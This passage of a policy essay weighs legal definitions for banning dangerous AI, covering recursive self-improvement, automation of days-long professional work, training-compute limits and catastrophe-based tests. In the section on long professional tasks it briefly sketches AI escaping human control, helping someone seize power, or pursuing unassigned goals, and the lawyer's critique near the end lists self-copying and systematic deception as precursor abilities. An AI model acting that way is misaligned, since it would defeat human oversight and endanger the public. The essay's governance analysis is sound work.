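The other proposal is Greg Casar's "skinny bill". He called for a ban on RSI the day after METR published its estimate about Anthropic, and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a narrow bill would be "a really important priority", according to Reason. For the details, he referred to the September bill, which bans the capacity for RSI, but his earlier explanation of that bill sounded more like a ban on the practice. Common Dreams paraphrased him as saying at its launch that RSI is models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

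A short bill is appealing because any bill would need Republican votes to get through the new Congress. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even with every Democrat in support, a bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Donald Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican House members. Wiblin names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have led the push for action on AI. He thinks 60 votes are probably achievable, but that an override would be hard without weakening the rules until they did little.

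A drafter who writes "ban RSI" still has to define RSI. Cunningham and colleagues observe that some people apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test based on results. A system makes a recursive gain if the successor it helps to build is better at improving AI, either because it needs less work for a similar improvement or because it achieves a larger one with the same resources. RSI requires these gains to continue from each system to the one it helps to build, so a single gain does not qualify.

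| Candidate wording | What has to be true | Share or speed-up | Capacity or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research trait in S. 5493 | A system can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | Either | Capacity |
| Automatability | AI can make improvements equal to human researchers' on its own, at equal cost | Share | Capacity |
| Field-wide pace | A system would push software progress past a set multiple of its recent pace | Speed-up | Capacity, judged by its expected effect |
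| Autonomous recursive self-improvement | AI does much of the work on successive improvements, with limited human direction | Share | Practice |
| Continuing recursive gains | Each system helps produce a successor that is better at making further improvements | Neither | Practice, judged by its results |

The test in *From Grind to Grasp* fits the word "recursive" best, which makes it the least suitable for a preventive law. One system has to help produce a second, and the second a third, before anyone can show that the gains are continuing. By then the loop the law was meant to prevent has already run twice. A test of automatability can be met before any loop begins, but using it as a legal trigger brings back the problem of banning a tool that drug companies want. For a narrow bill, the wording in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is the best starting point of the five. It describes conduct,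 applies from the first cycle and leaves the model legal for other uses. It would still need numbers or named decisions in place of "much" and "limited".

A law could also regulate the practice by limiting its speed. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a legislative outline that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which he said would keep humans in the loop of AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that the limit could make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors. The outline would also require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or deploying them internally, and would let the government block models that independent testers found unsafe.

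In the feedback model, if r = 3 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next two take 19 and 12 days. With a 60-day wait, at most about six successive generations of models could contribute to research in a year, and with a 90-day wait about four, even if training took no time. Evaluators would have two or three months with each model before it started work on the next. However, the wait would not limit how much each generation improved on the last, or stop older models from continuing the research in the meantime. A court could apply the rule by comparing two dates, without determining what share of the work AI does, but it would still have to decide which models count as powerful and what counts as helping to build a successor.

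Amodei wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. According to Common Dreams, AI safety experts argue that his proposal would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Casar replied the same evening that the law must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and again pointed to the September bill.

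## The case for a trigger on automating most professional work that takes days or weeks

Casar's reply to Amodei was about how powerful an AI system is, whereas a ban on the practice of automated AI research is about how a company builds one. A laboratory could hire 2,000 human researchers, rent an enormous number of chips and produce a system that can run companies, negotiate contracts and manage its own money, without AI doing most of the research. That ban would not cover the system, but a trigger on automating most professional work that takes days or weeks would.

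No known author has proposed a ban at exactly this line, and "medium-duration" does not appear to be an established term for work that takes days or weeks. The case therefore draws on people who define or warn about similar thresholds. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* comes closest. It grades artificial general intelligence by the length of task at which a system beats humans. A 1-hour AGI would beat humans at most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as giving a legal opinion. A 1-day AGI would also beat them at negotiating business deals, developing new apps and reviewing scientific papers, and a 1-month AGI at founding a startup or supervising a large project. Medium-duration work lies between the 1-day and 1-month grades. These grades were written as a vocabulary for forecasting, not as law.

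### Why broad competence over long tasks might be the danger

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the fullest argument for worrying about breadth. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. He describes AGI as the overlap of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A chess program has intelligence without generality, while a chatbot may have both and still need a person to direct it at every turn. Aguirre thinks the danger lies in combining all three, because that combination makes humans so effective and would allow machines to replace them wholesale.

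Long professional tasks are a practical test of all three, whereas a five-minute quiz question reveals very little about autonomy or generality. Someone who spends two weeks on a company's annual accounts has to plan the work, notice that a subsidiary's figures don't reconcile, chase missing invoices and drop an approach that isn't working. A system that does this unaided has shown a good deal of autonomy. If it can also draft a merger agreement and design a drainage system, it has shown generality too.

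It is less obvious how automating work such as accountancy could lead to catastrophe. The argument is that escaping human control, or helping someone seize power, would be a long project made up mostly of ordinary tasks such as raising money, renting computers, hiring people and writing persuasive letters. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup founder who has AI agents do market research, build a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors, with no oversight after the first instructions. These tasks are harmless desk work, but Kolt points out that the agents might breach a website's terms, infringe someone's intellectual property or mislead the investors, and that they might need to sign contracts or even go to court. A system that can do all this for a founder could also do it for a criminal, or in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it. Kolt also reports Amodei's description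 of superintelligence as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which many models work together and complete weeks-long tasks without supervision.

This argument is plausible but not proven. In ordinary work, a system's colleagues want the work to succeed, whereas a system trying to gain power would face opponents. A system that reliably finishes two-week jobs might still fail at a two-year campaign that it had to keep secret. So p, the probability that a system meeting the trigger is dangerous, could be fairly low for a system that barely meets it. It should rise as tasks get longer and as companies run more copies at once.

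A trigger on professional work has two practical advantages over one on AI research. The first is that outsiders can test for it. Frontier AI research happens inside a few companies, on their own code and chips, so an inspector depends on those companies for both the tasks and the access. Professional work is done at many firms. An agency could buy finished jobs from 200 of them, give the same briefs to an AI system, and pay practitioners to grade the results without knowing which were the AI's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies sometimes train a model on material very like the test. Using new briefs, which arrive every week, would help with this problem. Measurements of very long tasks are still unreliable, but the agency would at least control the tasks.

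The other advantage is that a developer can't easily escape the ban by removing one skill. The essay *the problem with defining an agi* compares the risk of companies getting around an AGI ban with tax avoidance, where multinationals stay just inside the rules and achieve most of what the law meant to prevent. It argues that an AGI ban that companies avoid 80 per cent of the time is not good enough. Under a trigger on AI research, a developer might train its model to do badly at designing AI experiments and go on selling it as a programmer. But if a law listed 100 occupations and banned any system that could do the work of more than half, a system that could do the work of 70 would have to lose its competence in 20 of them before it became legal, and the developer would lose customers with each one.

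### Four definitions that a legislature could adapt

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Of the well-known definitions, this is the closest to a trigger on automating most professional work, and Kolt quotes it in a law article. But economically valuable work also includes driving, cooking and bricklaying. If desk work made up 45 per cent of the value of all work, a system that outperformed every lawyer, engineer and accountant in the country, but did no physical work, would fall short of "most" and remain legal. To close this gap in a statute, a drafter would have to limit the clause to work that people do at a computer.

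OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a second definition, based on earnings. Hendrycks and colleagues report the threshold as $100 billion in profit, while *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, reports it as $100 billion in revenue. An auditor could check either number, but neither measures how dangerous a system is. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A dangerous system would also fall below the threshold if its developer never sold it.

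Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the psychology of human intelligence to define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split cognition into ten domains, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory storage, vision, hearing and speed, and give each 10 per cent of a total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. They specify tasks rather than fixed datasets, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, which would suit a law meant to last.

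Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they don't offer the score as a predictor of automation. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 per cent overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage. Developers work around this weakness by feeding a model very long inputs, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The memory storage score may therefore be more informative than the total for a trigger on work that takes days or weeks. A legislature could instead set the trigger at a minimum score in each of the ten domains, so that a high total couldn't hide a failure, but a developer could then avoid the ban by selling a system that lacks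 a single ability, such as hearing.

Aguirre's definition of full AGI requires performance at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks. Keep the Future Human concedes that no individual human meets this standard, only large groups of experts combined. The chapter also defines lower grades. The one that best fits professional work is "expert-competitive" AI, which does most tasks at human expert level with significant but limited autonomy. "Human-competitive" AI performs at the level of an average person. Examples of that grade include OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both on sale in 2024, so a ban set there would have outlawed products that millions of people already used.

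The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel on when AGI would exist, gives the most detailed standard. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

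Most of that definition could be copied into a bill, but the word "every" makes it unsuitable as a safety trigger. A system that beat professionals in 199 of 200 occupations but failed as an actuary would be legal. The panel's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and if so expected it in 2050. On that forecast, a ban using this standard would probably not be triggered for more than two decades. A footnote to the same survey also describes the standard differently, as outperforming "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. In a profession of 1,000 people, beating the 90th percentile means doing better than 900 of them, while beating top performance means doing better than all 1,000. That difference is tolerable in a forecasting survey, but a defence lawyer would use it to dispute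 whether a system met the legal standard.

| | OpenAI charter | Hendrycks and colleagues | Aguirre, full AGI | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | All economically valuable work | Ten cognitive domains, no occupations | Roughly all intellectual tasks | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human comparator | "Humans" | A well-educated adult | Top experts | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 |
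| Share required | "Most" | A score of 100 per cent | Roughly all | 90 per cent of tasks in each occupation |
| Cost limit | None | None | None | Five times human labour |
| Human help | "Highly autonomous" | Not stated | None needed | Not stated |

None of the four specifies a task length or a success rate, the two features that would make a trigger specific to work that takes days or weeks.

### Choices for the drafter

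A bill needs a list of occupations. The federal government already catalogues job descriptions for the whole economy, so a clause could cite that catalogue and select the jobs that people do mainly at a computer. Some jobs also involve physical work, such as an architect's visits to building sites. The simplest solution is to count only the non-physical tasks, as the survey does. The list also needs a fixed date, because AI will change what the jobs involve. If AI took over bookkeeping, for example, accountants might spend their time reassuring clients instead. If the law measured AI against whatever accountants did at the time, the threshold would rise with each advance in AI, and AI might never reach it.

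The range of task lengths determines how early the trigger applies. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* puts most tasks in white-collar jobs in the 1-hour grade, so a range starting at one hour would catch systems much sooner than a range of a day to a few weeks. A drafter must also specify whose time counts, since an accountant who knows the client may finish in two days what takes a newcomer five. Calendar time is a poor measure because a contract that takes three weeks to agree may involve only 12 hours of work and a lot of waiting for the other side to reply.

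An employer and a regulator would set different thresholds for the success rate. A firm that relies on AI for its tax returns wants success nearly every time. Someone with dangerous aims may accept a much lower rate, because they can try again. A system that succeeds on 20 per cent of month-long tasks has a 67 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts (1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67). This argument assumes that failures have few consequences and that the user can recognise a success, so it would not apply to a conspirator who will be arrested after the first mistake. Even so, the possibility of repeated attempts is a reason to set the legal rate lower than a business would.

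The drafter must also specify which people a system is compared with. Keep the Future Human argues that there is no single human level, because people differ enormously at any given kind of cognitive work. Comparing systems with the average adult would be nearly useless in tax law, because most adults can't do the work, and comparing them with the best practitioner alive would exempt systems that could replace almost everyone else. The most sensible standard for this trigger seems to be a competent practitioner, meaning someone a firm would hire. The bill should also cover systems that only match that person, since a system that runs in a million copies could replace competent professionals without surpassing them.

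The bill must then state what share of the work counts as "most" and how to weigh it. A system might handle six of ten listed occupations that together employ only a fifth of the workers. It would do most of the work if the bill counted occupations, but far less than half if it counted workers. The definition of superintelligence that the sponsors of S. 5493 gave on 23 September leaves the same gap with "most domains", and their earlier phrase, "a broad range of domains or tasks", is even vaguer.

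A limit on cost fits badly in a safety law. If a week of an accountant's time costs $2,000, the survey's limit allows an AI system up to $10,000 for the same job. A system that costs $12,000 falls outside the definition, although a government or a rich criminal could easily pay for it. If computing gets cheaper the following year, the same unchanged model meets the definition and its owner becomes an offender. The survey needed a limit because its question was about a commercially useful system. A ban could omit the limit, or set it so high that it exempts only absurdly expensive demonstrations.

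Human help is harder to exclude. A system that a person has to rescue twice a day hasn't done the job alone, but employees also ask their bosses questions. A workable rule might allow the system any clarification a competent contractor would ask for and count any correction of its work as a failure.

### A worked example on "most"

Imagine a system that succeeds on 80 per cent of day-long tasks, 50 per cent of week-long tasks and 20 per cent of month-long tasks. Measured by the hours people spend on them, these make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the work. The average success rate is

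0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.59.

A prosecutor would argue that a system which succeeds on 59 per cent of the work does most of it. The defence would reply that nobody can hand over a type of task to a machine that keeps failing at it, so a type should count only if the system succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time. Only the day-long tasks meet that standard, and they make up exactly 50 per cent of the work, which is not most of it. Both readings are reasonable, so whether the developer goes to prison would depend on which one the court accepts.

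Other small changes in wording alter the result. Suppose a week has five working days and a month has twenty. Then 100 days of this work consist of 50 day-long tasks, six week-long tasks and one month-long task. If the law counts tasks instead of hours, 50 of the 57 tasks are day-long.

| Rule for measuring the share | Result | Does the system do "most" of the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, weighted by hours | 59% | Yes |
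| Hours in task types with at least 80% success | 50% | No |
| Hours in task types with at least 50% success | 80% | Yes |
| Number of tasks in types with at least 80% success | 88% | Yes |
| Hours in types with at least 80% success, leaving out month-long tasks | 62.5% | Yes |

The rule that counts only task types with 80 per cent success is also too sensitive to small changes near that threshold. If success on day-long tasks slipped from 80 to 79 per cent, the average would fall by half a point, to 58.5 per cent, but the share that counts would drop from 50 per cent to zero. A developer near the threshold could make a system legal by making it slightly worse. The average changes gradually, and it gives some weight to occasional success on the longest tasks, which matters if a dangerous user can keep trying. Its drawback is that a system can count as a competent worker while failing at two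 fifths of the job, but that seems the smaller fault in a law about danger. Whichever rule a legislature prefers, it has to write the formula into the bill, because the word "most" doesn't specify one.

### Would the line come too late?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which can carry out the whole AI research cycle without human input, and they note that strategically important kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI. There are reasons to expect research automation first. Keep the Future Human suggests OpenAI's o3 with tools and a scaffold as a possible example of expert-competitive AI, "at least for mathematics, programming, and some hard sciences". Those are the skills AI research uses most. The sponsors of S. 5493 went further in their September release, which, as Reason points out, said existing models can "automate research to build smarter AI".

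If research automation does come first, the broad trigger might do nothing while the feedback loop runs. In Forethought's model, with r at 1 and a first doubling that takes 30 days, software becomes 32 times as efficient in five months. An agency could easily need that long to commission a set of month-long tasks, run them and grade the results.

Supporters of the broad trigger can answer this objection by lowering the threshold, either accepting a 50 per cent success rate or counting only tasks that take up to a week, so that the ban applies earlier. They can also argue that a law should leave the narrow research system that Cunningham and colleagues think possible alone until its successors become more capable in other fields. This second answer works only if other abilities spread slowly enough for the agency to notice, and people who fear an intelligence explosion doubt that they would.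 A bill could still include the broad trigger, but the objection makes it a poor choice as the only one.

### The most useful products

A system that could do most professional desk work would be among the most valuable products ever sold. Aguirre, who wants to prevent it, says that companies hope to capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion of annual output by replacing human labour. So by his own account, W, the loss from banning a harmless system, is enormous. If a system just over the line has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, the break-even formula makes banning it worthwhile only if M, the harm from leaving a dangerous one legal, is more than 19 times W. People who expect human extinction will easily accept that it is, but for those who expect something like a severe industrial accident, the trigger is much too broad. The problem is not distant if the president of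 OpenAI was right to tell the public, as Axios reported, that Astra might already qualify as AGI.

Aguirre replies that people can get most of the benefits from what he calls Tool AI, systems that may be extremely capable but don't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks such tools could speed up science, improve medicine and make human experts more effective. To encourage them, he would exempt their makers from the strict liability he wants for systems with the dangerous combination of all three.

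This reply gives up more commercial value than it seems to, because a firm whose accountants check the AI's work every day must still employ them, and much of the value lay in not needing them. The supervision may also be easy to remove. Suppose an AI system prepares a set of accounts over eight days and stops each evening for an accountant's approval. If an engineer can delete the approval step in an afternoon, the owner can let the system work unsupervised at any time, and a capability ban with the words "can easily be modified" would cover it anyway. Exempting supervised systems makes sense if developers can build in supervision that is slow and expensive to remove, or if the law regulates use and lets people own the model. A licence with stricter conditions for systems that work unsupervised for longer would destroy less value than a ban, but it would leave dangerous systems in existence.

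### A safety law or a law about jobs

A statute that defines dangerous AI by the occupations it can perform will look to many people like job protection, a subject Sanders has also campaigned on. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), a report by his minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff reached this figure by asking ChatGPT to read federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. They did not test whether any system could do the work, so their method would not be a suitable model for a legal finding.

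The staff's estimates show how far the trigger's purpose differs from protecting jobs. They include 89 per cent of fast-food and counter workers, 64 per cent of accountants and 47 per cent of truck drivers. A law to protect jobs would cover all three groups. The trigger on medium-duration cognitive work would cover only the accountants, and it would apply even if no accountant had been dismissed, because it depends on what a system can do and not on how employers use it. Many narrow programs could also cause mass lay-offs without any of them meeting the trigger.

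People in international security have also long considered the breadth of work an AI can do. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions, quotes a 1997 definition from that field. It describes AI that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

Some supporters don't see the overlap with jobs as a problem. Aguirre counts the rapid automation of most cognitive jobs among the dangers, along with the concentration of power in a few companies, and he argues that many of these risks would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted. A legislator who agrees will include lost livelihoods in M, while one who cares only about catastrophe will leave them out and want a higher threshold. The bill should state which harms it aims to prevent, since judges often turn to a statute's purpose when its words are unclear.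 A court might well interpret "most professional work" by counting workers if it took the statute for an employment law, but it might ask what the system could do if nobody stopped it if it took the statute for a security law.

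## The case for other lines: training compute, capacity for catastrophe, harm done

A test of what a model can do may come too late, because a dangerous system may already exist by the time training ends. Legislators who don't want to rely on one can base the ban on the amount of computation used in training, define the banned system by the catastrophe it could cause, or regulate harm and careless conduct rather than capabilities.

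### A limit that developers can calculate in advance

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. For language models, the usual approximation is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. During training, an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips, their speed and the hours they have run. Neither the developer nor the inspector has to decide what counts as research, or how much of a profession's work counts as "most".

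The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a detailed ban based on training compute. Its paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The team would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but says nobody can confidently predict this beforehand, so it uses compute as a proxy. It also wants to stop dangerous models before training produces them, because once such a model exists, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is harder to monitor.

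The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training above 10^23 operations on models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10^24, many with openly released weights. A treaty can't stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large changes to them. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors check that the run uses only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 operations need no approval.

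Drafters can set clear numerical thresholds and still make mistakes about what those thresholds trigger. The commentary on the same article says that runs in the middle band need reporting but not approval, which contradicts the article. A company that reported a run of 10^23 operations and started it the same day would comply with the commentary but violate the treaty.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so training it again would be illegal. The largest runs have now probably exceeded 10^26, a hundred times the limit, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Scher and colleagues compare their proposal to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships they already had. A 2026 conference version of the paper adds that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous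 abilities, and that a limit set too high could be disastrous. In the break-even formula, Scher and colleagues accept a very large number of wrongly caught systems because they put M, the harm from missing a dangerous one, at human extinction. The technical body of their proposed treaty could reduce that number by exempting uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24.

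A limit on chips supports the limit on training. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so running nonstop they would need at least a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could reach the monitored band but would struggle to reach the banned one. Inspectors could also restrict the speed of the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

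Most existing laws that use compute thresholds impose duties on developers rather than ban models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as S. 2938 does.

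| Rule | Operations in training | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitored band | 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, written approval, approved methods only |
| MIRI draft, further training of older models | More than 10^23 | Ban |
| MIRI draft, new training | More than 10^24 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption that brings safety duties |
| California and New York laws | More than 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties, mainly for large developers |

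The highest figure is ten thousand times the lowest, mostly because the rules have different consequences for developers. A legislature can set a reporting duty at almost any level without much harm. A ban at California's 10^26 would still let anyone retrain nearly every existing model, while a ban at 10^24 would stop every leading company from training new general-purpose models.

### How quickly a compute figure goes out of date

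Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a result that needs C operations today will need C/g^t after t years. The time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is

log 10 / log g years.

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that g is 3. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in 2.1 years, and a statute with a limit of 10^26 will no longer cover it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), at the same rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

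More recent estimates are higher. Anson Ho's review of the evidence for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), gives a best guess of a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted trends to the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The median trend was a 16-fold gain a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The paper's forecast for the following year, which also took other studies into account, was about 20-fold.

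| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, as Scher and colleagues use it | 3× | 2.1 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, December 2025 | 20× (2× to 200×) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |

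None of these figures is firm. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and tests of ability become too easy within a few years, so researchers often fit a trend to a handful of models. Ho says the growth rate estimated in one of his own papers could be as much as nine times too high, because the paper made the questionable assumption that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compared individual models directly, found yearly gains between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and called the method quite unreliable. But a drafter doesn't need a precise rate, because even at a twofold yearly gain, the slow end of every range in the table, developers could match a model trained at the compute limit with a tenth of the compute in less than one presidential term.

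By Ho's best guess, a result that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^24 in two years and 10^22 in four. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in a week. If the requirement fell only threefold a year, it would take 8.4 years to reach that level. Because the compute needed keeps falling, Scher and colleagues fear that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

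Some of the efficiency gain comes from methods that a simple count of operations leaves out. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Unless the statute counts the large model's compute towards the small model's total, a developer could use an older, legal model to train a new one that stays far below the limit. Using more computation when a model answers a question also improves its performance without adding to its training compute. According to a title in *AI software progress*, a list of Epoch AI's research, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A limit set between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the later and generally stronger model.

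### Can a compute limit keep up?

One answer is to let officials lower the threshold quickly. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. S. 2938 requires a joint resolution for a similar change, and passing one may take longer than the tenfold fall it is meant to correct for. However, each reduction in the threshold brings more hospitals, universities and small firms under the ban.

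Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Their draft covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, alternatives to machine learning, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Officials would classify each restricted activity as either controlled or banned. To detect violations, they could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers live and work, and place auditors inside organisations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable.

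The restriction answers the objection, but it lacks the precision that made compute attractive. The draft restricts training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required. A researcher whose method reduces compute by 30 per cent would have to ask an official whether it counts. As an American precedent for controlling ideas, the paper cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats some nuclear information as secret even if a private citizen discovers it. The paper acknowledges that it is unresolved whether this rule is constitutional.

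There is some evidence that the decay would slow under a strict limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many efficiency gains depend on scale. It estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade for large training runs, but perhaps only 20-fold, or about 35 per cent a year, for runs of 10^16 operations. If developers could not train above 10^24 operations, they would lose the gains that appear only in bigger runs. But the 20-fold estimate is for runs a hundred million times smaller than that limit, and the figures for large runs are extrapolations because, as Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations.

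The same study attributes 72 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to one change in model design, the move to the transformer. A law could therefore work well for several years and then fail soon after a single paper is published. Scher and colleagues worry most about this case, because steady threefold progress would at least give governments plenty of warning.

Forethought warns that automated AI research could make a compute limit lose its effectiveness faster, so the limit would fail soonest in the situation that supporters of a research trigger fear. Scher and colleagues say they want to halt progress before AI can automate research, so their compute ban is partly an early and very broad ban on automating AI research.

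### Defining the system by the catastrophe it could cause

A definition based on catastrophe doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper. The MIRI draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition applies regardless of how a company built the system or how many operations the training took. S. 5493's second test is similar but wider, since it also covers a system that could disempower humanity without destroying it.

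By the standard of the break-even formula, capacity for catastrophe is the best possible trigger. Every system that meets it has the power to cause the feared catastrophe, so p equals 1 by definition. If the court gets the facts right, the ban can't cover a weather model or a tax program. The trigger also describes what the public debate is about, unlike a number of operations or a list of occupations.

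It is hard to establish whether an AI system has the power to destroy humanity. A full test is out of the question, and no safe examination can replace it. An inspector can assess a bomb without setting it off because physicists know how much explosive power a given design has, but there is no comparable way to assess an AI system. Its power also depends on things outside the model. One copy on an isolated computer might be harmless, but a million copies with the same weights, money and laboratory access might not be. A developer could therefore argue that its model lacks the power to destroy humanity as long as it stays where it is.

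The MIRI draft deals with this by requiring the parties to presume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in violation of the training limits aims to create superintelligence. Inspectors who found an unapproved run of 3 × 10^24 operations would have to prove only its size and the lack of approval, not what the model could do or what its developers intended. The catastrophic definition states the treaty's purpose, but enforcement depends almost entirely on the compute limit.

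Unlike the EU presumption, this one includes no procedure for rebuttal. A university that trained a protein model with 2 × 10^24 operations and forgot to seek an exemption would, absurdly, count as pursuing superintelligence. In a treaty, governments can settle such a case through diplomacy. A criminal statute would do better to make the unauthorised run itself an offence, because a court might well refuse to let prosecutors assume a defendant's intent. The presumption would also become less useful as training gets more efficient. After a few years, a dangerous run could stay below the compute limits and not trigger the presumption, leaving inspectors with a definition they can't test.

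### A lawyer's objection, and the replies

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a September 2025 essay by a lawyer with experience in technology companies, argues against bans that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. If the outcome defines the offence, nobody can enforce the ban until the outcome has occurred, and extinction would leave no one to enforce it. The essay recommends banning measurable steps that come before the outcome, as nuclear controls do. Inspectors watch for 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and they don't have to decide whether a weapon might end humanity. The essay's examples for AI, offered only as illustrations, include a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

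Strictly speaking, the objection doesn't apply to the MIRI definition or to S. 5493. Both refer to what a system could do, so a violation can occur before any disaster. In practice the objection still matters, because without an accepted test for that capacity, a prosecutor may have no convincing evidence until the disaster happens.

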